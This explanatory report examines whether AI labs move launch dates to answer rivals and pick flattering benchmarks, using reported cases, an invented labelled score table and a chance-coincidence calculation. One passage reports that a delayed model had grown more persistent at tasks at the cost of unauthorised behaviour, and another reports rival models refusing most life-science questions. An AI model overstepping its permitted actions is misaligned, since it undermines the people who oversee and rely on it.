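# Do AI labs time model launches against rivals and choose flattering benchmarks?

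## What a model launch claims, and three ways it can mislead

A model launch is a company's public release of its new AI model, usually with test scores to show how good the model is. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and their competitors now launch so often that rival models regularly appear within days of each other. Some observers suspect that companies move their launch dates in reaction to competitors, and that they pick the tests, rival models and test settings that flatter their own product.

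### Launch day

The main document is the launch page, where the company announces the model and shows the scores it chooses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page for a model released on 3 September 2026, is typical. OpenAI starts by calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and gives three near-perfect scores, in mathematics, abstract puzzles and software exploitation. It then presents praise from early customers, prices, and many tables comparing Astra with its predecessor (GPT-5.6 Sol) and with models from Anthropic and Google. Many of the rivals' cells are blank, and in some rows another model beats Astra. Seventeen footnotes explain how OpenAI ran the tests or where it got the other companies' numbers.

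A longer technical report, which companies usually call a system card, tends to come out the same day. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published with that model on 17 November, is largely about risk, covering biological and cyber capabilities, AI that speeds up its own development, and safeguards. It may also describe test methods. Companies also revise these documents after launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 is dated 9 June and lists corrections from 11 June. Anthropic had put the wrong model's name on several figures and given the wrong effort level (the setting for how much work a model puts into an answer) for one test. A reporter writing on the first day would have used the uncorrected version.

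Reporters mostly work from the company's material, sometimes after a briefing. NDTV repeated the "world's most intelligent" line and quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, telling reporters that Astra was a "generational leap in capability". The next day, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported the scores but warned that they all came from OpenAI and that nobody had independently reproduced any of them by the time of release. It also wrongly said that OpenAI had compared Astra only with its own previous system, when OpenAI's tables have columns for Claude and Gemini.

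Which model was "best" in late November depended on who was testing and on what. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, it put the model 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released eight days earlier, on a test of professional work (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026). The same day, Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own model tests, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Fable 5.2, and found no improvement in coding over GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Nine days later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own 206-task benchmark but called it bad at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026).

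### An invented score table

Suppose a company called Northgate launches a model, Alder 3, on 14 May, two days after a competitor launched Birch 2. The first two columns of scores are from Northgate's launch page, and the last two are from an outside tester a week later.

| | Alder 3 (Northgate) | Birch 2 (Northgate) | Alder 3 (outside) | Birch 2 (outside) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeFix, 500 programming repairs | 72%* | 66% | 67% | 66% |
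| LabQuiz, 300 science questions | 88% | 85% | 88% | 85% |
| DeskWork, 200 office tasks | not shown | not shown | 51% | 60% |
| Overall index | not shown | not shown | 140 | 142 |

\* Northgate's own test software, up to three attempts per task. Birch 2 had one attempt.

CodeFix, LabQuiz and DeskWork are **benchmarks**, fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, used to compare models. Birch 2 is the **comparator**, the rival or earlier model whose score is shown next to the new model's.

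The starred note is about the **harness**, the software around a model during a test, including prompts, tools, memory, retries and limits. The harness can greatly affect a score. On one test of writing software exploits, OpenAI reported 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and explained in a footnote that a 300-turn limit had lowered the score. The same model scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits.

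The right-hand columns come from an **independent evaluator**, an organisation that runs the tests itself and is not the model's developer. The bottom row is a **capability index**, one number that combines many benchmark results for a model. Artificial Analysis and the research group Epoch AI each publish one, but on different scales, so the same model can score 61 on the first and 166 on the second. The **reported gap** is the developer's score minus the evaluator's on the same benchmark. For Alder 3 on CodeFix, it is 72 − 67 = 5 points.

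### Timing, selection and inflation

People who complain about launches tend to run three claims together.

**Timing** is the claim that Northgate changed the date or hour of its launch because of Birch 2, which would make it a reactive launch. The table contains no evidence about this. Northgate could have planned to launch on 21 May, moved the launch earlier when Birch 2 came out, and still printed all three benchmarks, with 67% for CodeFix and the nine-point loss on DeskWork. The launch would then be reactive even though the scores were fair.

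**Selection** is the claim that Northgate ran DeskWork, saw Alder 3 lose, and left the row out for that reason. It could do this on a date it had fixed months before, with a CodeFix score of 67% and every printed number accurate, and readers would still think that Alder 3 wins on every benchmark. The claim includes the reason for the omission, so it would be false if Northgate never ran DeskWork or left it out because of faults in its scoring, even though the page would look exactly the same. *GardenBench* (2026), a paper on a small daily test of language models, treats selective publication by developers as a well-documented problem, now that companies announce so many scores themselves.

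**Inflation** means that a published result makes a model's ability or lead look greater than a neutral test would. Northgate's 72% is inflated because comparing three attempts against one turned a one-point lead into a six-point lead. The CodeFix row would still be inflated if Northgate had launched on the planned day and printed its DeskWork loss in full. Inflation doesn't require an intent to mislead, either. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, a sharp 2024 attack on launch announcements, the safety researcher Lawrence Chan allowed that exaggeration is not always deliberate, because measuring models is hard, and that specific claims about scores are "almost always correct". Northgate's claim is correct in that sense, since Alder 3 did get 72% with three tries.

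The practices can be connected. For instance, a company that brings a launch forward has less time to test. But readers can't infer an unreliable score from a report of a rushed launch, or a rushed launch from a score that nobody can reproduce.

### Why a few days might matter

The most obvious motive for timing a launch against a rival's is press attention. The company that launches second also chooses how to present the first company's model in the comparison. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, and Kanchwala named both models in the headline *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra; Claims Lead Over Claude Fable 5.1*.

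A model can lose the "best model" title within days. In a version of Epoch AI's *Models* list from before the November launches, OpenAI's model of 3 September ranked first on the group's capability index with 166, and Anthropic's model of 1 September ranked second with 164. No older model scored above 163, so Anthropic's model led on that measure for two days.

Sales give a better idea of how much a delay matters. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks weekly revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. The median frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch ramp, and newer models from rivals took four fifths of the share that such models lost. The paper's regression puts the decline at about 7% a week. At that rate, a model's lifetime share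 equals roughly fourteen weeks at its opening level (1 ÷ 0.07). Holding back a finished model for a week while rivals improve therefore gives up something like 7% of its lifetime share, or 1% a day, which is a real but not dramatic loss.

The figure is probably high for the market as a whole. OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one string of text in their software, while big enterprises with negotiated contracts, which switch more slowly, are absent from the data. The figure is a reason to launch early, which is different from launching just before or after a particular rival. An existing model's share fell by about 23% in the four weeks after a comparable rival's launch, compared with about 21% in the rare four-week stretches without one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this comparison cannot establish how much of the decline rivals cause, so they rely instead on which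 models gain the lost share.

For enterprise buyers, the argument is more about being ahead when a customer chooses. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April, so the lead does change. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes argued that Anthropic has to win such customers quickly and then embed itself in their work to make leaving costly. If Rolfes is right, a customer who chooses a lab while it is ahead may stay for months after it falls behind.

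Investors also watch model launches. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company needs to sell shares to the US public, on 26 October, two weeks before it launched Fable 5.2. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) blamed the company's slower third quarter partly on a period when its models compared poorly with others. Prediction markets marked Anthropic down only about 4% on the revenue news, which he attributed to traders already knowing about the models. None of this shows that Anthropic chose its November launch date with investors in mind. Every large developer has these motives all year round, so they don't reveal which dates a company moved.

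### Ordinary reasons for close dates and uneven tables

AI labs launch models often. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a paper on coding tests, surveyed the main releases of six large developers over the year to 21 October 2026 and found 39 that reported a public coding benchmark, including 12 from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. That is about one every nine days, not counting small models or other companies. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), which covers 288 models from 25 organisations, also found that releases accelerated markedly from the second quarter of 2024.

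Companies with similar development cycles would crowd the release calendar even if none of them looked at another's dates. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple mathematical model. Each release requires a fixed amount of evaluation, safety work and serving setup, so a company holds back minor improvements until the accumulated gain justifies that work. If it waits for a gain of size Δ and improves at rate g, it releases every Δ/g weeks. If N such companies release out of step, a comparable AI model arrives about every Δ/(Ng) weeks. Six companies on twelve-week cycles would produce one every two weeks. The mathematical model treats rivals' behaviour as fixed when a company decides whether to release, so it cannot rule out that companies react to one another.

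Score tables also differ for ordinary reasons, such as benchmarks becoming too easy. Once several models score above 90% on MMLU, an old multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it no longer separates the best models from the rest. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU score reported for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. The same paper warns that a developer may also drop a test because of cost or strategy, and readers can't tell the reason from the missing score alone.

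Companies are also selling somewhat different things. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* pitches professional work at lower cost, with a second model for everyday use, whereas Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* leads with coding, finance and the sciences. Safeguards complicate comparisons more than marketing does. OpenAI left two Claude models out of three life-science tests because, by its account, they refuse most of the questions. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when safeguards flagged a prompt, an older model answered it in Anthropic's own apps, but outside testers using the programming interface got a refusal. A tester could count the refusal as a failure or let the older model try, so two honest evaluators could easily publish different scores for the same product.

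### What each kind of evidence can show

Reports of internal plans, from leaked documents or company insiders, are the best evidence on timing because they can show the original launch date and why the company changed it. Their reliability depends on the source, and outsiders can rarely check them.

Companies and their staff sometimes disclose their own benchmark practices. A footnote about a harness is reliable evidence of what the company did, but weaker evidence that it made no difference. Insiders can reveal more. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as telling an interviewer that the results for the company's 2025 Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. His statement is strong evidence about selection and inflation at one launch, but it doesn't show how large the effect was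 or explain the launch date.

Public dates can show that two launches were close together, but not why. Even when a lab does move a launch date, it may do so for reasons unrelated to a rival's schedule. For example, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had delayed GPT-6 Astra earlier in the year over its cyber capability.

Readers can see which results a score table omits, but not why. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reported that the launch materials had no result for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work, and called the omission odd given how Brockman was presenting the model. It is odd, but OpenAI may have had a poor score, no score, or a low opinion of its old test.

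Outside tests are the main check on inflated scores. *GardenBench* cites a 2023 case in which outside researchers measured 65.2% on MMLU where Google's Gemini paper reported 71.8%, both with five worked examples in the prompt. A difference in test harness may explain the 6.6-point gap, and a single gap cannot show whether developers in general overstate their scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) examined results from many models and found no statistically significant sign that developers were tuning for the benchmarks they report or reporting scores strategically.

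## Launch dates that were moved because of a rival

Reports from insiders are the best evidence that a company moved a launch because of a rival. The company's public statements about its schedule are weaker evidence, because the executives who make them know the facts but also care how the launch looks. The weakest evidence is that the two launches happened close together.

The table grades the main cases since December 2025 on this basis.

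| Launch | Rival launch | Gap | Best evidence that the date moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), 11 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google), 18 November | 23 days | Insiders reported a change of plan; OpenAI disputed the reason |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI), same day | Minutes | Press reports that Anthropic moved its launch 15 minutes earlier |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), 23 April 2026 | Anthropic's latest model | 7 days | Closeness only |
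| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 3 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic), 1 September | 2 days | Closeness only |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna (OpenAI), same day | Hours | Insiders reported a competitive motive, but no original date |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), 17 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 9 November | 8 days | Closeness only |

GPT-5.2 is the case with the best evidence of a substantial change to the launch date, and also the one with the widest gap between the rival's launch and its own. A search for reactive launches that looked only for close dates would probably have missed it.

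Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in February 2023 that OpenAI gave its staff about two weeks to release the chatbot that became ChatGPT, partly because executives worried that a rival would release one first. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come more slowly without the rivalry between those two companies. In May 2024, OpenAI presented GPT-4o one day before Google opened I/O, its annual developer conference. Google had published the conference date well in advance, so OpenAI could have picked the day before from the start. In that case, it would have timed the launch against a rival without moving it, and there would be no changed plan to report.

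### GPT-5.2 and the "code red"

Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat OpenAI's best model on several tests when it came out in November 2025. On 1 December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent staff a memo declaring a "code red". According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), Altman called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including AI agents and advertising.

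The memo is good evidence that OpenAI felt pressure, but it was about what staff should work on. A code red is also less unusual than it sounds. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had previously declared one whenever it wanted staff to concentrate on a single goal.

On 5 December, The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in the month but had brought it forward, perhaps to 9 December, because of competition from Google, according to its sources. The Wall Street Journal also reported that the model could appear that week as OpenAI raced to respond, according to Keegan's summary in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1. *When Speed Beats Perfection* (Garner,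 2025) reports that some employees had reportedly argued that the model needed more time and that management overruled them, but this commentary repeats the claim second-hand, so it deserves less weight than the reports about the date.

OpenAI gave a different account on launch day. Fidji Simo, who runs the company's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) also quoted Simo as saying that OpenAI had worked on the model "for many months", and executives added that selected customers had been testing it for "several weeks". Kahn pointed out that this would mean the model was finished before the memo.

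The two accounts are partly compatible. Simo denied that the code red determined the release week, whereas The Verge's sources attributed the timing to competition from Google, which began two weeks before the memo. A model that took many months to build can also be released two weeks early. The customer testing provides little evidence either way, because if "several weeks" means three, it started around 20 November, before the memo but two days after Gemini 3 Pro came out. The accounts do conflict over Simo's broader statement that nobody should see GPT-5.2 as a direct response to Google's model.

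The Verge's account is probably right. Six days before the launch, its sources gave a date that was off by only two days, so they evidently knew something about the schedule. But the launch confirmed only the new date, and the original date and the reason for changing it still rest on anonymous sources. If those sources were right, the launch moved by at most 20 days, because OpenAI had already planned it for December.

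### Fifteen minutes in February

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) noted that the launches came within minutes of each other. TechCrunch reported that both companies had planned to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time, but that Anthropic moved its release 15 minutes earlier. ForkLog's *OpenAI Counters Anthropic with the Release of GPT-5.3 Codex* repeats this account under a headline that presents OpenAI as the company reacting, although only Anthropic was reported to have changed its plan.

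Anthropic's 15-minute change is the clearest example of a launch that moved, because ForkLog reports both the old time and the new one. It is also the least consequential example, since 15 minutes could not have changed the model or its scores. ForkLog gives no reason for the change, but Anthropic presumably wanted to be first.

It is harder to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic launched in the same time slot. One company may have learned the other's plan and copied it. But both also had Super Bowl advertisements that Sunday, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude*, so each had a reason to have something new to sell by the end of the week. Mid-morning in California is also a natural time for a San Francisco company to announce a product. OODA Loop calls the launches "synchronized", which fairly describes their timing but implies planning that may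 not have happened.

### A motive without an original date

The reporting on Anthropic in September 2026 is unusual because it came out before the launch. On 19 September, Reuters cited three sources who said Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum since GPT-6 Astra (*Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, carried by The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic declined to comment.

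About two weeks after its release, Astra already accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by Ramp, an expense-management company, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. Developers on OpenRouter had just spent more in a week on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years. Some investors told Reuters they were reconsidering Anthropic's position ahead of its planned share sale. Others thought Astra posed little threat because large companies take so long to change suppliers.

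Three days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna within hours. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, saw the overlap as a sign of rivalry between the companies. All three models were cheaper alternatives to the flagships, and Anthropic pitched Opus 5.5 as matching Fable 5.1 while costing around 40% less to run than Opus 5.

The link between the two stories is uncertain because Reuters did not name the model under discussion or report an original launch date. Opus 5.5 was the next model to appear, but the sources could have meant Fable 5.2, the stronger model that Anthropic launched in November. Anthropic may also have planned all along to launch Opus 5.5 that week, even if it welcomed the chance to answer a rival.

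OpenAI's timing also has an ordinary explanation. Nolan noted that the company often follows a flagship with lower-priced versions, as it had done with GPT-5.6. Sol and Luna came 19 days after Astra. Either company may still have chosen the hour of its launch after seeing the other's announcement, but nobody has reported this.

The episode is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders weighed a competitor's success when they discussed a release, but weak evidence that they changed a date. It is also awkward for the company, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay on 12 September calling on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. Altman had supported him, and both companies were releasing new models ten days later.

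### Launches with only closeness to go on

At the start of September 2026, four companies launched models in three days. The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (with its sibling Mythos 5.1), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google and Meta both launched on 2 September, between Anthropic and OpenAI. *GPT-6、Gemini、Muse密集迭代，大模型王座不再稳固* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道, reports that one model was overtaken in only five hours.

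There are no public reports that any of the four launch dates was changed, although the cluster looks like a chain reaction. OpenAI's history is slight evidence against one, since it had already delayed Astra earlier in the year over the model's cyber capability. In a crowded calendar, a delayed model will often come out near a rival's launch anyway. Estimating how often chance alone would produce such a cluster requires the whole calendar.

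OpenAI announced Astra before customers could use it, as Schoon (2026) pointed out in the headline of *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world’s most intelligent and aligned model'*, and this would fit a hurried announcement. That same afternoon, Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported OpenAI's claim to have surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. OpenAI could make this claim two days after Fable 5.1, before most people could check it. But a company worried about overloaded servers would also delay access, and OpenAI had suffered an outage earlier that day.

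The evidence is even weaker in other cases. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) correctly noted that GPT-5.5 came one week after Anthropic's latest model, but the timing alone does not show what either company planned.

There is also no public report that Anthropic moved the November launch of Fable 5.2 or that OpenAI moved that of GPT-6.2 Astra. The prices are more suggestive of a reaction to a rival. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Anthropic had priced Fable 5.2 at 20% below GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens (chunks of text) going into the model and $40 per million coming out. That exactly matched Anthropic's new price, according to *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026). Both companies had cut their prices from $10 and $50. OpenAI may have chosen the same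 cut independently, but matching a rival's price is much easier than bringing a launch forward.

### Dates that moved for other reasons

Labs do not always rush to answer a rival's launch. On 28 September 2026, six days after Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) explains that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Willison's November comparison skips GPT-6.1 Astra, going from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released 50 days after OpenAI announced the delay.

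The delay was costly if newer rivals reduce a model's sales as quickly as Zhang and colleagues estimate. OpenAI accepted that cost, although the announcement was also convenient because AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington the next day, amid growing pressure over safety. OpenAI published both the change of plan and a reason for it, which it has never done when bringing a launch forward to beat a competitor. Companies like to explain caution but have little to gain from admitting that they rushed, so the public record probably understates how many launches were reactive.

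Governments can also move launch dates. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July, after the government had reportedly approved a broader launch (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze*). Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 became available the same day (Platformer, *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*). The timing resembles that of the 5 February launches, but OpenAI could not have launched much earlier regardless of what Meta did.

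### What a company can move at short notice

The hour of a launch is the easiest thing to change. Anthropic's 15-minute shift in February required little more than agreement among the people carrying out the launch, and perhaps a message to reporters who had the story in advance.

A company can also announce a model before customers can use it. OpenAI announced Astra on 3 September, and Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reported that it was reaching Business and Pro customers a day later. The announcement gets the press coverage, so a company with a finished model can respond to a rival's launch within hours and give customers access as server capacity allows.

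Vague schedules can also hide a change of launch date. When Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, it promised two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, "over the coming weeks". It could release them on any day in that period, including the day of a competitor's launch, without visibly changing its schedule. This is another reason outsiders depend on leaks.

Simo told reporters that "we don't turn around these models in just a week", and there is no reason to doubt OpenAI on this point. Developers need months to train a large model and refine its behaviour. Outside testing takes time to arrange, and customers need days or weeks to try a model on real work. A launch can also be tied to other products. On the day it released GPT-5.6, OpenAI merged its programming tool into its desktop app, introduced a new work agent and retired its web browser. OpenAI could easily have moved that launch by an hour,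 but to launch two weeks earlier it would have needed all the other changes ready too.

A company that launches a model within days of a rival's launch must have had it nearly finished already, so it can't have built the model in response. It can still choose when to stop polishing and testing, and it has the most freedom over timing if it keeps a finished model in reserve.

These limits are loosening as AI does more of the work. ForkLog reported that OpenAI's staff used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to find bugs and evaluate performance while developing it, and Altman wrote on launch day that using the model had helped OpenAI ship it much faster. If that continues, companies will be able to speed up work that used to take a fixed amount of time.

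### Whether an earlier date means less testing

It depends on how much slack the schedule had. Take Northgate, the invented company, which planned to launch Alder 3 on 21 May and brought it forward by seven days to 14 May. If Northgate expected to finish its tests on 12 May, it had nine days of slack and loses no testing. If it expected to finish on 19 May, it had two days of slack and loses five days of testing, unless it can run the remaining tests faster. In general, when a company moves a launch forward by *m* days and has *s* days of slack, it loses

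max(0, *m* − *s*)

days of testing. Journalists sometimes find out *m*. They almost never find out *s*.

For Opus 4.6, *m* was 15 minutes and the loss was effectively nothing. For GPT-5.2, *m* was between a few days and 20 days, if The Verge was right. Employees reportedly wanted more time, which suggests there was little slack. But Garner's account is that they thought the model needed more work, which doesn't necessarily mean that safety tests were unfinished. Simo said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed the safety protocols, which leaves open how long the tests ran.

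The best-documented case of time pressure on safety testing involved GPT-4o. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush new tests for catastrophic risks to meet the company's May launch date, and had compressed the work into a single week. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. The problem in that case was that leaders would not move the date. When a model is late, keeping the launch date can shorten testing as much as moving it forward can, whether or not a rival influenced the deadline.

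Anthropic's September launch is harder to judge. One of the sources in The Straits Times story said the company was still evaluating the safety of its next model as it debated the release. If that model was Opus 5.5, the evaluation was continuing three days before launch, which could mean haste or just the normal final stage of testing. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 had gone through its most rigorous alignment testing so far (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and that outside groups had also evaluated it. That work could hardly have begun and ended in three days, so most of it must have been under way before Reuters published. Outsiders can't tell whether competition shortened the tests without knowing how long they were meant to take and how long they took.

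A company can also respond to a rival by delaying its own launch. If it waits a week to avoid sharing the headlines, it gains a week for testing. Most of the known cases are of earlier launches, but delays may be underreported, because people who leak to reporters are more likely to complain about being rushed than about having too much time.

### Whether government access slows quick reactions

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before release. According to an October 2026 analysis on the legal site Lawfare, the order explicitly does not require licensing, but the way the government has handled releases since then amounts to licensing in practice.

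If companies gave the government the full 30 days, access to GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, would have started by 18 October, 22 days before Anthropic launched Fable 5.2. OpenAI would have needed a nearly final model by then, and could not have moved the release forward in response to Fable 5.2 unless the government finished early. Opus 5.5 was supposedly a response to Astra, but government access to it would have started by 23 August, eleven days before OpenAI released Astra. Anthropic could still have chosen the launch day, but it would have decided to prepare a release before Astra came out.

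A waiting period like this would limit sudden launches of models that the government had not yet seen. But a company could still finish the 30 days, keep the model ready and launch it an hour after a competitor. The rule might even encourage companies to hold models in reserve, because a company without one could not respond to a rival's launch for a month.

The actual limit is probably weaker. The framework is voluntary, "up to 30 days" can mean far fewer, and a company's cheaper models may not count as its most capable. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about how the framework operates. The June request over GPT-5.6 shows that the government can delay a launch. Since then, four companies have launched in three days and two have launched within hours of each other, so whatever the government requires has not spread the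 dates out.

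## How many close launches chance alone would produce

For three of the six launches in the last section's table, the only evidence that a rival influenced the date is that the rival launched at about the same time. That evidence is weaker the more often launches would fall close together if every lab ignored the others.

### The basic count

Suppose that two labs launch *a* and *b* times in *D* working days, that each spreads its launches evenly at random, and that neither looks at the other's dates. Any given launch by one lab then has a 1 in *D* chance of sharing a day with any given launch by the other. The labs have *a* × *b* such pairs of launches between them, so the expected number of same-day pairs is

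*a* × *b* ÷ *D*

If two labs each make 12 launches a year, on random days in a working year of 250 days, they would share a launch day about 0.58 times a year (12 × 12 ÷ 250), or roughly once every 21 months. Five labs launching at that rate form ten pairs, so they would produce about 5.8 same-day pairs a year, and the chance of a year without any is 0.3%.

Many suspicions concern launches a day or two apart. Including two working days on either side widens the window to five days and multiplies the expected count by five, to about 2.9 a year for two labs and 29 for five. With five labs, a lab's four rivals have 48 launches a year between them, so any given launch has a 63% chance of falling within two working days of at least one rival launch.

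A launch date close to a rival's is therefore weak evidence by itself that the launch was reactive. Suppose someone initially thinks that one launch in five is reactive and that 90% of reactive launches land within two working days of a rival's. Learning that a particular launch was that close should raise their estimate of the probability that it was reactive only from 20% to 26%.

### Which launches count

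The formula multiplies the two labs' launch counts, so its result depends heavily on the definition of a launch. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counts only flagship models and major new versions. The SLR-Eval paper counts main releases that reported a public coding benchmark. LMMarketCap's *model release tracker* includes smaller models and variants, and *OpenAI vs. Anthropic vs. Google*, a newsletter analysis of late 2025, covers every product update.

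| What counts as a launch | OpenAI, per year | Anthropic, per year | Expected same-day pairs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major models (SwiftAlerts) | 5 | 6 | 0.12 |
| Main releases with a coding benchmark (SLR-Eval) | 12 | 11 | 0.53 |
| All model releases (LMMarketCap) | 65 | 32 | 8 |
| All product updates (*OpenAI vs. Anthropic vs. Google*) | 150 | 130 | 78 |

The last two rows show half-year figures scaled up to a full year. Anyone who loosens the definition of a close launch after seeing the dates can find more coincidences.

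A strict definition of a launch can also exclude a real pair of close launches. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a finance paper, lists 29 flagship launches by five labs. It includes Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 but not GPT-5.3-Codex, so it omits the year's best-known same-day launch.

The launch date also needs a definition. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording a model's announcement, online availability and release of weights (the files needed to run it) as separate milestones. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and opened online access on 16 July 2026, but released the weights eleven days later. A rival's launch in late July could be close to the weights release but not to the announcement.

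### Real launch calendars

No published study appears to have tested whether AI launch dates are closer together than chance predicts. Economists have compiled lists of launches to see how financial markets respond. For instance, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines bond yields around 30 major releases. These studies take the dates as given, but anyone can apply the formula to their lists.

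*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) gives dates for 47 launches by eight labs from November 2022 to August 2025. That makes 948 pairs of launches by rival labs over about 702 weekdays, so the formula predicts 1.35 same-day pairs. The list has one, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude on 14 March 2023. The formula predicts 6.8 pairs within two working days of each other, and the list has two. A count that low would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

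If anything, these labs avoided launching close together, but that result depends on the window used. With a window of three working days, the list has six pairs against 9.5 expected by chance, which is not an unusual shortfall.

The 29 flagship launches from April 2024 to March 2026 show a similar pattern. No two rivals launched on the same day, compared with 0.67 such pairs expected by chance, and one pair launched within two working days of each other, compared with 3.3 expected. That pair was GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, in a week when the date of Google's conference was already public.

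The cases in the last section suggest that 2026 has been more crowded. They include at least four same-day pairs: OpenAI and Anthropic in February and September, OpenAI and Meta in July, and Google and Meta in September. If six developers make 39 releases a year, as in SLR-Eval, and the four other than OpenAI and Anthropic launch equally often, the formula predicts 2.4 same-day pairs, and chance would produce four or more about 22% of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic's two shared days look more unusual, with a probability of about 10%, but people singled out these two companies because of the coincidences.

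### Clusters of several labs

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect clusters of launches. It models two companies whose AI systems improve with time, where the first to release gets the larger share of the market. Each would gain by releasing just before the other, so both release early and at the same moment. Qi calls November 2025 the most striking confirmation, because xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released models "within six days".

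Qi's dates run from 12 to 24 November, a span of nine working days. If five labs each launched 12 times a year at random, four of them would launch within the same nine working days several times a year. At six launches each, it would still happen about once every two years. Qi gives examples but no statistical test, and chance could explain this one without a race.

The prediction also depends on the companies being identical. When Qi lets one company develop faster than the other, the faster one releases first and the slower one waits for the date that suits it best. A race can therefore spread launches out as well as bunch them.

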